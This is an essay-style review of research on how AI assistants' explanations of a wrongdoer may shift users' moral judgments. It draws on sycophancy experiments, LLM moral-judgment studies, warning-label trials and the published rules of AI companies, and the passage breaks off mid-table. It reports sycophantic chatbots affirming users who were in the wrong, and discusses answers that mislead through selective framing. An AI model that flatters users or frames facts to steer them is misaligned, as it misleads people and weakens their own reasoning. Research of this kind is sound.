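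All three experiments compare approval with disapproval, so we don't know how much of each gap comes from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered adding neutral replies, but found that people often took these as approval. Miller's participants similarly assumed that a psychologist who explained harmful behaviour was lenient about it. Users may therefore not see an assistant as neutral when it explains what someone did without saying whether it was wrong.

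In the live chats, the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did, and fewer than one in ten of its replies suggested considering that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues think this may partly explain why people became less willing to make amends. This is plausible, but the chatbots also differed in their verdicts, and no experiment kept the verdict the same and varied only how much the reply said about the other person.

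### How large the effects are

Cohen's d is a poor way to compare these experiments because the researchers calculate it differently. Teng and colleagues report a d of 0.83 right after the chats that pushed for leniency. Dividing the drop of 0.50 by the typical spread of the ratings before and after the chats, as in the first example about Daniel, gives about 0.58. Cheng and colleagues give no d, but if the two groups were equal in size, the confidence intervals for the live chats imply roughly 0.6 for how right people thought they were and 0.25 for willingness to repair.

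It's easier to measure how far people moved as a percentage of the scale's full range. A move from 1 to 7 on a seven-point scale, or from 1 to 9 on a nine-point scale, would be 100 per cent.

| Experiment | What changed | Comparison | Points | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock juries on Robert Harris | Outrage at a murderer | Life history or crime alone | −0.57 | 10% |
| Teng and colleagues | Immorality of a stranger's act | After or before a chat pushing for leniency | −0.50 | 6% |
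| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Belief that one was right | Affirming or disapproving chatbot | +1.04 | 17% |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Willingness to repair | Affirming or disapproving chatbot | −0.49 | 8% |

A chatbot trying to make people more lenient about minor wrongs changed their judgments no more than a lawyer's account of Harris's childhood changed those of the mock jurors. The largest change in the table was in people's judgments of their own conduct, where they had a motive to believe the chatbot. This is also the only judgment of right and wrong for which the comparison group heard the opposite view. Krügel's gaps of around 50 percentage points also come from comparing opposite recommendations, and they were measured with a yes-or-no question, on which a small change of mind can flip the answer. An assistant that merely explains why Daniel killed someone is unlikely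 to produce gaps anywhere near that large.

People's opinion of a wrong also seems to change more than their view of what should be done about it. Teng's participants kept the punishment roughly the same, and in Cheng's live chats, participants' willingness to repair changed less than their belief that they were right. The mock jurors were less outraged at Harris but no less likely to vote for the death penalty. The user might therefore think somewhat better of Daniel after talking with an assistant and still want him to serve the same sentence.

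### From the user's own quarrels to Daniel

In one of the experiments on imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but the reply influenced their judgments about equally in both cases. Krügel and colleagues found the same with their moral advisor. Neither experiment was about a third person's crime, and finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. Still, the results give some reason to think that the older research on human explainers applies to AI assistants, and that a life history that calms people when a lawyer tells it would also calm them when an assistant does.

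Cheng and colleagues also wrote some of the replies in a warm, friendly tone and others in a flat, machine-like one. The tone had no significant effect on how strongly people believed they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. If that holds for explanations, a cold account of Daniel's childhood could make the user about as lenient as a sympathetic one.

The findings on sycophancy are much harder to apply to this question, because an assistant that sides with the user needn't side with the wrongdoer. Cheng's live chats always involved a conflict with another person, and the chatbot presumably made that person look worse by telling the user that she was right, though the researchers didn't measure this. If a woman writes angrily about the father who beat her, a sycophantic assistant would tell her that her anger is justified, and she might blame him more. If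 she writes that he had a terrible childhood and couldn't help it, the same assistant would agree. So sycophancy probably strengthens whatever attitude the user starts with. It would lead to leniency mainly among people who already want to excuse the wrongdoer, such as Daniel's sister or somebody who supports his group.

The habit of leaving the other person out might carry over more directly. An answer to "Why did Daniel do it?" is naturally about Daniel. Even an assistant that isn't trying to please anyone can discuss his father, his loneliness and the afternoon with the pistol without mentioning the man he killed. In the live chats, the user knew the missing person and could have thought of them on her own. But a user asking about Daniel has never met the man he shot, and may know only what the assistant tells her about him.

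## How assistants judge wrongdoers, and what their makers ask of them

A user who knows about Daniel only from an assistant depends on what its answer includes and how it describes him. Researchers have tested how language models, the systems behind these assistants, judge people who behaved badly. AI companies have also published rules for how their models should answer. These rules show what the companies want, but the models may not follow them.

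### Patients who damaged their own health

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce tested how language models judge patients rather than offenders. They gave the models stories about two people who need the same scarce treatment, such as a donated kidney. Patient A has always lived healthily, while patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, which may have contributed to the illness. The models rated patient B's responsibility and, in some versions, decided who should get the kidney or whether to leave it to chance.

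The researchers tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. They ran seven both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. They took the human answers from earlier studies.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the behaviour? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is it unfair to decide by B's behaviour? (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
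| How many gave the kidney to A? | 67.6% | 9.4% with extended reasoning, 24.7% without |

Both averages in the first row are near the top of the scale, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. People and models had more room to differ on how responsible B was for getting the disease and for losing the treatment. Models with extended reasoning still gave ratings close to people's, but models without it assigned less responsibility. Turning on extended reasoning raised the ratings in five of the seven models tested both ways. If this carries over to crimes, a user asking about Daniel may get a more lenient answer from an assistant that doesn't use extended reasoning.

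The wording of the question mattered too. Models of both kinds were much less likely than people to say that it was B's *fault* that B did not get the kidney. Hosseini and colleagues compare this with Malle and colleagues' theory of blame, and suggest that the models accept that B caused the outcome but resist the further step of condemning B for it. A simpler possibility is that the models, which judged it unfair to allocate the kidney by behaviour, put the fault with whoever did so. The question was about not getting the kidney, so a model could answer no and still blame B for the drinking.

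### Responsibility without a penalty

Most of the models let chance decide who got the kidney nearly every time. Hosseini and colleagues summarise the contrast as "Humans hold accountable; LLMs [large language models] refuse to". That is too strong, because holding someone accountable does not require imposing a penalty. A doctor can tell a patient that his drinking ruined his kidneys and still refuse to move him down the waiting list.

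The models' written reasoning supports this more modest reading. The researchers looked at cases in which a model rated B highly responsible but still chose chance. In most of them, the model acknowledged B's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. This resembles the position of Pickard's clinicians, who hold patients responsible without wanting them to suffer for it.

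It is hard to say what such a model would recommend for Daniel. It might call him fully responsible and still oppose a harsh sentence. But many people think prison should depend on what someone deserves, though they would never use that standard to decide who gets a kidney or other medical care. A model could make the same distinction.

Models also differ from one another in their judgments. Llama-4-Scout gave the kidney to patient A almost every time and never left it to chance, which made it stricter than the human participants. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people overall, but it gave the kidney to patient B in about a fifth of trials, while only 3.2 per cent of people did. So two users who ask different assistants the same question might get quite different judgments.

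### What the wrongdoer could have known

Some versions of the story varied what patient B knew about the risk. B either knew, did not know but could easily have found out, or did not know and had no easy way to find out. People's ratings hardly changed. The models' ratings of responsibility and fault fell sharply when B had no easy way to find out, but only slightly when B could easily have found out.

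On Pleasants's account of excuse, the models did better than the people in this case, and their leniency looks like a correction rather than a weakening of moral judgment. Hosseini and colleagues note the possible objection that, because reliable health information is unequally available, a model that reasons this way will be more lenient towards patients from badly informed communities. Whether that is unfair depends on whether those patients had less chance to know.

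The researchers also tried versions in which a person or an AI had wrongly assured B that the behaviour carried no risk. The models treated B much like a patient who had never had access to the information, and the source of the assurance made little difference.

Daniel had a false assurance too. His commander told him that the stranger was an informer, and in one version of the example he heard no other news for two years. A model that treated him like the misled patient would excuse him a good deal. The comparison is weak, though, because a smoker who has never heard that smoking damages the kidneys doesn't know he is doing any damage, whereas Daniel knew he was killing a man and was deceived only about whether the man was an informer. Nobody in the kidney stories hurts anyone else on purpose, so these experiments don't show whether models would treat the two cases differently.

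### From ratings to explanations

Hosseini and colleagues prompted each model to answer as a study participant would, by giving ratings and making a choice. But a user who asks why Daniel shot a man gets several paragraphs. A model could rate Daniel's responsibility at 5 out of 5 and still write an answer that is entirely about his father.

Models and people can also give similar ratings while attributing different motives, as the title of *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) states. This difference matters more for explanations than for verdicts. Suppose a model and a human reader both rate Daniel's blame at 6 out of 7, but the reader thinks he wanted to protect his friends, while in the model's answer he craved the commander's approval. A user would read about the craving, and the matching ratings would not help predict how she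 will respond to it.

To measure how assistants handle such questions, a researcher could collect their explanations and record whether each one mentions the victim, identifies a point at which the offender decided to act, or states facts the assistant was not given. The researcher could then change only who seems to be asking, for instance the dead man's sister in one version and Daniel's sister in another. If the answer to Daniel's sister contained more excuses, that would suggest sycophancy rather than a settled view of Daniel.

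### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the highest rules, which mostly forbid things such as helping to cause physical harm. Instructions from developers, who build products on the models, rank next, followed by those from users. Much of the document consists of defaults that developers or users can change, and even hints in the conversation can override the weakest defaults.

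OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must increasingly show good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. So the 2025 rules on sensitive topics are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants, though their wording may have changed.

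Those rules allow the assistant to explain Daniel. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) states that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model does not cause significant harm. The 2025 Spec let models analyse extremist ideas but not promote them. An assistant may therefore report that Daniel's group accused the government of stealing land and that he believed its informers deserved to die. Stating the group's accusations as facts would come much closer to promotion.

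An assistant that invented a childhood for Daniel would clearly break the rules. The 2025 Spec warns against "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" and recommends expressing uncertainty. Honesty under the new Spec also includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is unsure of. An assistant with no information about Daniel's father would have to say so, or make clear that it was describing young recruits in general.

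The Spec is less definite about moral judgment. The 2025 version asked for an objective point of view on contested questions but did not expect neutrality on moral questions with wide agreement. Hardly anyone outside Daniel's group would defend shooting a stranger on a commander's word, so the assistant can call the killing wrong. But thoughtful people disagree about how much to blame Daniel, given his childhood and the pressure from his comrades. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains OpenAI's reluctance to rule on morality in general, which suggests that the assistant should set out the considerations on blame and let the user weigh them.

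The value of human agency supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America describes it as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec adds that a model should consider how the user might respond to "relevant information" and "overlooked consequences", but should not act as if she has already made the decision it predicts. The Spec's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. In Daniel's case, the assistant would likewise mention that some recruits refused such orders, if it knew that they had, but would not steer the user towards the amount of blame it expected her to settle on.

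Care, the last of the five values, means among other things attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The killing affects the dead man's family, but Daniel's family might read the answer, and so might a user who went through something similar as a child. Care gives the assistant a reason to be considerate to all of them, but it doesn't determine how much of the answer each should get.

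Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A good example of a difficult case would be a kind answer about Daniel that never mentions the man he killed. It contains no false statement and promotes no ideology, but it could leave a reader with a badly incomplete picture.

### Who can change the answer

Many of the rules are defaults, so users and developers can ask for something one-sided. A law student, for example, might ask an assistant for the best plea for mercy, knowing that the prosecution would tell the story differently.

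A developer's instructions are more troubling because, as the 2025 Spec notes, users may not know about them. Suppose a company builds a true-crime app on an OpenAI model and tells the model to make every offender sympathetic because listeners enjoy such stories. A user who doesn't know about this instruction is less likely to notice that the app is making her more lenient. The rules against deception and promoting extremism would still limit what the developer could ask for, but a sympathetic tone and a long, true account of an offender's childhood wouldn't necessarily break either.

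OpenAI can add its own hidden instructions. In its March 2026 article, it pledged not to use them to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The pledge doesn't cover the instructions other companies write into their own products.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. The constitution relies more on Claude's judgment, so it is less likely to contain a rule that settles a case like Daniel's, but its passages on honesty are closely relevant to how an assistant should explain him.

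Claude may choose what to emphasise and may frame things with compassion, but it must not create a false impression through selective framing, even if every statement is true. Suppose an answer describes the beatings, the loneliness and the commander's pistol, but leaves out that two other recruits had refused to shoot and gone home unharmed. Even if each sentence were accurate, the user would conclude that Daniel had no real choice. The constitution forbids this if Claude knows about the two recruits and means to give that impression.

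Omissions are hard to judge when they mislead nobody about a particular fact. If the answer never mentions the dead man, the user doesn't form a false belief about him but does think about him less. Claude has to judge whether this is selective framing or a compassionate choice of emphasis. What is compassionate also depends on the user, since gentleness towards Daniel might comfort his mother but wound the dead man's sister.

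Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid being deliberately vague. If the user asks directly whether the killing was wrong, it would be a poor reply to say that these situations are always complicated. Claude could say that the killing was wrong but that the degree of blame is harder to judge. It may also decline to give an opinion, as long as it does so openly.

Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's own reasoning and to be wary of pushing its views on them. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that a slight push in one direction could affect society more than one person's opinions would. People who read a columnist who always dwells on killers' childhoods can also read columnists who don't. If a widely used assistant had the same habit, it would repeat it in every conversation about a crime, and its users would have fewer chances to hear anyone disagree.

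An assistant that ended each explanation by declaring the offender fully to blame would also press one view on millions of people, even when the offender had a good excuse. But Miller's reading experiment suggests that readers may not take an answer that leaves out blame as neutral. Giving users the facts that count for and against an excuse serves the constitution's concern for their reasoning better than avoiding the subject does.

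### Intentions and behaviour

OpenAI's 2025 Spec said that the models then in use did not yet fully reflect it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, the company said the same about the new version in October 2026 and added that it was exploring new training methods.

OpenAI has also built a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. These tests can detect when an assistant refuses to discuss extremism or makes up facts about a suspect. They are less suited to questions that the Spec leaves open, because two answers about Daniel could both comply with it but leave the user with very different feelings about him.

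It is equally hard to infer what makers intended from what their models do. Hosseini and colleagues think that training on human feedback may have strengthened the models' preference for equal chances, since it penalises answers that look discriminatory. They doubt that this explains everything, because the models rated allocation by behaviour as unfair rather than just avoiding the choice, and extended reasoning did not weaken the preference. The preference also appeared in models from several companies with different published rules. If assistants do tend to excuse offenders, that could likewise come from the text they learned from or from what human raters happened to reward, without any company having asked for it.

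## Which ways of explaining keep responsibility in view

An assistant that follows its maker's rules still has to choose what to put first, whom to make the subject of its sentences, and how much to say about the man who died. Some of these choices may help the user keep holding Daniel accountable, but they should still let her excuse him where the facts support it. Researchers don't seem to have compared such choices in an assistant's answers about a crime, so the evidence comes from mock jurors, readers of short stories, and people discussing their own quarrels.

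### Reasons and choices

According to Malle's theory of blame, people who judge an intentional act look for the person's reasons. A life story doesn't supply them, which is a reason to state what Daniel believed and decided alongside what shaped him. If an answer goes straight from the beatings to the shooting, the user may assume that Daniel never really decided to shoot.

But reasons can also lower blame. Korman and colleagues tested whether people use reasons to justify their actions, citing beliefs or desires that others find acceptable. Their participants recounted an offence they had committed, rated the blame, explained what they had done and rated the blame again. The explanations contained far more beliefs than desires. When the initial blame was high, even beliefs did not reduce it.

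Most users would blame Daniel heavily from the start, so telling them that he believed the man was an informer may not reduce that blame much. This inference goes well beyond the experiment, though, because its participants were explaining their own offences. An assistant can also limit the risk by making clear that the belief was Daniel's and, if the assistant knows, whether the belief was true. Naming what he could realistically have done instead may help too, since people blamed an agent more after considering options that a language model had listed.

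An interactionist explanation, which combines Daniel's craving for approval with pressure from the group, helps show why he fired when someone else might not have. People who oppose exonerating perpetrators seem to prefer such explanations, so they may be readier to accept this one. But a reader could find an explanation convincing and still become more lenient.

### Wording that makes the act seem inevitable

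"His past made him shoot" implies that Daniel had no choice, unlike "his past made it harder for him to refuse," though both may seem like fair summaries of his life. The students who discussed Robert Harris did not begin to doubt that he could have held back until someone argued that his childhood had left him little chance. Phrases like "his brain drove him to it" may have a similar effect.

The choice of grammatical subject can matter as well. Niemi and Young (2016) describe an experiment by Young and Phillips in which participants read about one person forcing another to do something wrong. Participants thought the first person had forced the second more when the description focused on the first than when it focused on the second. So if the assistant makes the commander the subject of every sentence, the user may think Daniel had less choice than if it made Daniel the subject.

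Niemi and Young ran an experiment in which they changed the wording of stories about rape. Participants blamed the victim less when the language focused on the perpetrator. They also cite research in which passive sentences with the victim as the subject were associated with a stronger impression that the victim had caused the assault. When mentioning the dead man, an assistant might therefore do better to write "Daniel shot him" than "he was shot by Daniel".

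These experiments measured how much responsibility readers assign to a victim, or how much force they see. They don't show that making Daniel the grammatical subject would lead readers to blame him more, and a user who asks about him is already thinking about him. The wording may matter most when the assistant is also writing about his father, the commander and the group, and could easily write as if they did everything in the story.

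### How many people with the same history do no harm

A base rate is the share of people in a group who do a particular thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 young men commits a serious violent crime, and that 4 in 100 do among those whose fathers beat them. An assistant could truthfully say that young men whose fathers beat them are four times as likely as young men overall to commit such a crime, or that 96 in 100 of them never do. A user who read the second statement would probably think Daniel had more choice than a user who read the first.

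Stevenson's jurors often made this argument unprompted. In the best direct test, by Monterosso and colleagues, base rates mattered, but less than whether the cause was physiological. So a base rate might make some difference to the user, but probably not enough to cancel the effect of a paragraph about Daniel's brain chemistry. The participants read short stories and answered questionnaires about them, which is fairly close to reading an assistant's answer, though they could not ask what the numbers meant.

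Base rates can also make people think worse of someone's character. Psychologists have long suggested that people are more likely to attribute an act to character when few others would have done it, although experiments have had mixed results. A user who learns that 96 in 100 men with Daniel's childhood never hurt anyone may conclude that he must be unusually cruel. The figure doesn't show that, or how hard it was for him in particular to refuse.

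The comparison group an assistant picks matters even more. Most men with violent fathers don't kill, but most of Browning's policemen did, and most of Milgram's participants gave the highest shock. If nearly everyone in Daniel's position had fired, that would count towards an excuse. An assistant that cited only the figure for violent fathers would be cherry-picking, just as it would if it left out recruits who had refused.

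### What happened to the victim

An assistant explaining why Daniel fired can easily leave out the man he shot. Experiments on victim impact statements, in which victims or their families tell a court how a crime affected them, give some idea of what might change if the assistant included him.

*Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* (Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reports four such experiments with 881 people in total. In one, mock jurors read about a convicted murderer, then read statements by the victim's fiancée and father. Some read brief statements, in which the fiancée said little more than that the couple had planned to marry. Others read fuller ones, in which she described how the murder had destroyed her plans and the father said he would never get over it. Those who read the fuller statements gave the defendant an average culpability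 rating of 6.31 out of 7, compared with 6.05 for the others. In another experiment, about an armed robbery, the averages were 4.56 and 4.01. Both differences were a little under 0.3 standard deviations and barely statistically significant.

Jurors in the robbery case also gave verdicts, and 46 per cent of those who read the victim's fuller statement convicted the defendant, compared with 27 per cent of those who read the brief one. But the victim's pain and fear are not evidence of who committed the robbery. Information about a victim can therefore lead people to hold someone responsible without good grounds, which is as much a failure as wrongly excusing him.

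The effect is also not very consistent. Skorinko and colleagues summarise a review of earlier research in which statements from victims led to harsher sentences in five of seven sentencing experiments, but to more death sentences in only seven of 24 death penalty experiments.

In the murder case, the defence lawyer asked some jurors to take the defendant's perspective. The request didn't make them think he was less culpable, but they felt the least empathy for the victim's family. They also found it harder to imagine the family's position (4.11 out of 7) than jurors who weren't asked (5.03), although all of them had read the family's statements. A user who concentrates on how Daniel saw things may similarly find it harder to keep the dead man in mind, even if the assistant mentions him.

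Sharing a victim's pain can make people too harsh. In one experiment in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* (Patil, Calò and colleagues, 2017), participants read about people who had caused harm by accident. Those told to share the victim's pain chose more punishment than those who were not, but did not think the act was more wrong. The difference between these two effects fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). People who cause harm by accident often have a very good excuse, so the extra punishment is hard to defend.

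So it seems reasonable for the assistant to say who the man was and what Daniel did to him, because that is part of what happened. A long description of how the man's daughters grieved might make the user blame Daniel even more, but the user wouldn't learn from it how easily Daniel could have refused.

The word "victim" can affect whom readers support. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which 2,941 Americans read invented news reports about assaults or about a police officer who shot an unarmed civilian. Some reports called the accused person or the officer the victim, others called the other party the victim, and the rest didn't use the label. Participants tended to give more support to whoever had the label, even in the police shooting, where nobody disputed the facts.

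The effect was reliable only among participants who cited the victim language when asked what had influenced them most. Flusberg and colleagues think these people took the label as a hint about who deserved support. Since participants' own answers determined who was in this group, it's hard to say why the others were less affected. The support scores also combined empathy with ratings of responsibility. Still, calling Daniel "another victim of the conflict" might win him some sympathy without giving the user any new facts.

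### Judging before explaining

Conder and colleagues tested whether the order of information changes how severely people punish someone. Participants read about fairly mild offences, such as tripping a stranger in a café, and about the offender's background, which was either difficult (for example, growing up in poverty) or ordinary. In both experiments, with 132 and 316 Americans, a difficult background led to less punishment only if participants read about it before the offence. They could see both passages when they chose the punishment, so they hadn't forgotten one of them.

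The researchers also compared planned offences with impulsive ones. In the second experiment, people who read about the offence first punished planned offences more severely than impulsive ones (4.91 against 4.38 out of 7). People who read about the background first punished both about equally (4.57 and 4.55). An answer that opens with Daniel's childhood might therefore make the user pay less attention to how deliberately he acted.

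But she already knows that he killed someone, like the participants who read about the offence first, and for them the background made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the Harris experiment, in which students heard about the murders first and still became less outraged when they learned about the murderer's childhood. One possible reason is that Conder's team measured punishment rather than anger. Another is that they paired backgrounds with offences at random, so the background often did little to explain the offence.

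The assistant could also ask the user what she thinks of Daniel before it explains anything. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study rated every act before the chatbot discussed it, and their ratings still moved, so committing to an opinion doesn't seem to protect people from persuasion. But it might help the user notice a change. If she had rated Daniel's blame 6 out of 7 and now thought it was 4, she could ask herself which fact had changed her mind, and she might reconsider if she couldn't name one. However, a user who has stated an opinion may defend it even after she learns of a real excuse, and asking everyone for a moral rating before answering a simple question would be tiresome.

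### Questions instead of a verdict

Krügel and colleagues found with the trolley dilemma that some people adopt an assistant's verdict whether or not it comes with reasons. An assistant that asks questions instead might leave more of the judgment to the user. It could ask what she thinks Daniel knew, or what would have happened to him if he had refused.

An assistant's questions can also influence the user's judgment. The chatbot in Teng's experiment ended every turn with a question while it tried to change people's ratings. "What must it have been like to grow up with that father?" invites the user to argue for leniency, while "What could he have done instead?" invites her to argue against it. Miller's participants became more lenient when they produced explanations themselves, so repeatedly asking the user why Daniel did it could make her more lenient than a direct answer would. Asking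 about both pressure and alternatives seems safer, though nobody has tested such questions on this kind of topic.

### "Explaining is not excusing"

An assistant could instead give the explanation and add Browning's reminder that explaining is not excusing. The reminder is true, and it may correct a user's mistaken impression that the assistant is being lenient. But Miller's readers thought the psychologist was lenient without becoming more lenient themselves. A disclaimer could therefore have changed their view of the psychologist and left their judgment of the perpetrators the same.

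No published experiment seems to have tested this disclaimer on its own. In Gill and Zungu's Harris experiment, even several arguments for ignoring his history did not restore the students' outrage, so a single sentence would presumably have less effect.

A disclaimer might also make the rest of the answer more persuasive. In one of the studies in *Always Check Important Information!*, a basic disclaimer did not change how credible people found AI-generated content, but disclaimers about AI's strengths and about its limitations both made it seem more credible. A user who reads that explaining is not excusing may likewise decide the assistant is being careful, and trust its account of Daniel more.

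### Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot

The best evidence on whether a warning can reduce a chatbot's influence comes from an experiment published in June 2026. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. All of them talked to the same chatbot, which had the affirming instructions from the live chats described earlier, but the researchers randomly assigned them to see one of these banners above the conversation:

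- no banner
- a basic label stating that the chatbot was an AI and not a human
- a sycophancy warning: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being

The table compares each label with no banner. The figures are Cohen's d, with a minus sign for a decrease.

| Outcome | Basic label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
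|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

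The warning with harms also lowered participants' opinion of the quality of the replies (d = −0.14). None of the labels made them feel less understood or validated. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling understood and validated may be what influences people, so a warning changes how they assess the chatbot without reducing its effect on them. They also suggest that a general warning may not seem personally relevant, because people tend to think others are more easily influenced than they are.

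The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the article's title implies. Each warning reduced how objective the chatbot seemed by 0.11 standard deviations, and participants' belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but the two drops were almost the same size.

The researchers had also decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the 95 per cent confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For belief in being right, the intervals for the two warnings included improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit is still possible. But even an improvement of 0.20 would remove only about a third of the gap between the affirming and disapproving chatbots in the earlier live chats, which was about 0.6 standard deviations on this measure.

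The failure of the warning labels doesn't show that adding facts about the offender's situation would also fail. A label warns the user that the chatbot may be biased without identifying which statements are wrong or what the truth is, so she has to work out for herself how far to adjust her opinion. A sentence such as "Two other recruits refused and went home unharmed" gives her a fact about Daniel's situation that she can use even if she trusts the assistant completely.

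"Explaining is not excusing" is more like the labels, because the assistant is telling the user how to take the answer without adding anything about what Daniel knew or could have done. But the comparison isn't exact, because people had a motive to believe the flattery that the labels warned them about, while most users have no such motive to believe the best of Daniel.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing how chatbots reply instead of using labels. For instance, chatbots could include several perspectives or ask questions that help users reason. Their experiment did not test either of these changes.

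### Two sample answers

The answers below are illustrations that no researcher has tested on readers. They contain the same facts about Daniel. In this version of the example, he had seen two recruits refuse the order he later obeyed.

**Answer A**

> Daniel's father beat him for years, and he left school at fifteen without a friend. It is no wonder that he fell under the spell of his commander, the first older man who approved of him. When the commander told him that a stranger was an informer, he believed it. Everything in his life had led to the moment when the pistol was put in his hand in front of the others, and the stranger, a 41-year-old bus driver with two daughters, was shot dead. Daniel had seen two recruits refuse the same order and go home unharmed, but a young man with his past was never going to refuse.

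**Answer B**

> Daniel shot and killed a stranger, a 41-year-old bus driver with two daughters, because he believed his commander's claim that the man was an informer. The commander handed him the pistol in front of the others, which probably made it harder to refuse. But Daniel had seen two recruits refuse the same order and go home unharmed, and he decided to fire. His past may help explain that decision. His father beat him for years, he left school at fifteen with no friends, and the commander was the first older man who approved of him.

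| Answer A | Answer B | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the father's violence | Opens with the shooting | Conder's participants ignored how planned an offence was if they read about the offender's background first. |
| "was shot dead" | "Daniel shot dead" | Answer A doesn't name anyone as the person who fired. |
| "Everything in his life had led to the moment" | "he decided to fire" | Answer A leaves no point at which Daniel made a choice. |
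| "was never going to refuse" | "probably made it harder to refuse" | Answer A treats the pressure as irresistible, while answer B treats it as a matter of degree. |
| Mentions the two recruits only to set them aside | Uses the two recruits as evidence that he could have refused | The same fact supports accountability only if the reader sees what follows from it. |

Only answer A says that Daniel "was never going to refuse". This is a claim about what he was able to do, and nothing in the facts supports it. If answer A made users more lenient, the cause might be that claim rather than sentence order or grammar. An assistant could remove the claim and keep the rest of the answer, including the sympathetic opening.

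Answer B also depends on the facts of the case. If the commander had shot the two recruits, the answer would have to include that, and the user should come away with a much stronger sense that Daniel had an excuse. Neither answer covers whether the bus driver was an informer. An assistant that knew would need to tell the user, who might otherwise believe the commander's claim about the driver.

### Is this just another way of steering people?

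A critic could object that answer B is moral persuasion, because the user asked why Daniel did it and the assistant arranged the facts so that she would keep blaming him. Some users may have had good reasons to be more forgiving.

The aim should be for the user to base her judgment on facts such as what Daniel knew and how hard it was to refuse. The objection would be right if the aim were to keep blame high, and some of the methods could serve that aim very well, as the extra convictions in the robbery experiment show. Answer B tells her about both the commander's pressure and the two recruits, and it doesn't tell her how much to blame Daniel. Every answer has to begin somewhere and make someone the subject of its sentences, so the assistant would still influence her if it left these choices to habit.

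The assistant still risks lecturing people who don't need it. A woman who asks why her father beat her knows that it was wrong, and may find a reminder insulting. But Niemi and Young note that many victims report blaming themselves. A plain statement that her father chose to hit her might relieve her, especially if she has always wondered what she did to provoke him. The assistant can say this in half a sentence, without adding a paragraph about accountability.

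Others have the opposite worry, that an answer without moral language will mislead. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user states her view and asks what to do next. An assistant that simply offers suggestions seems to accept that view. Users may also be accustomed to approval. On average, the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the poster in 51 per cent of Reddit quarrels where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

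A user who asks about Daniel usually hasn't defended him, so if the assistant doesn't say he did wrong, it isn't agreeing with anything she said. She may still take the silence as a sign that the assistant thinks the matter is morally complicated. Describing the act accurately does much to prevent this. "Daniel shot a bus driver who had done nothing to him" contains no moral terms, but few readers would think its author was undecided about the killing.

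### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out which of these answers works best, researchers would need to compare them with each other and with no explanation at all. All participants could first read the same short news report about Daniel's crime and then one of five replies, chosen at random:

- an answer of the same length to an unrelated question, such as one about the history of the town
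- a causal account like answer A, but without its unsupported claim
- the same account with "Explaining this is not excusing it" at the end
- the same account with a short paragraph about the man Daniel killed
- an answer like B that states his reasons and choices

The researchers should also vary whether Daniel has a good excuse. For half the participants, the report and the explanations would say that the commander held a second pistol to his head, and the explanations would leave out the two recruits. Without this comparison, an answer that made people harsh towards everyone would look like a success.

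Each answer would then have two scores. Its *drift* is how much it lowers blame, compared with the unrelated answer, when there is no second pistol. Its *sensitivity* is how much less people blame Daniel when there is a second pistol than when there isn't. A good answer has a drift near zero and a high sensitivity. The averages below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Blame, no second pistol | Blame, second pistol | Drift | Sensitivity |
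|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answer | 6.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Causal account | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
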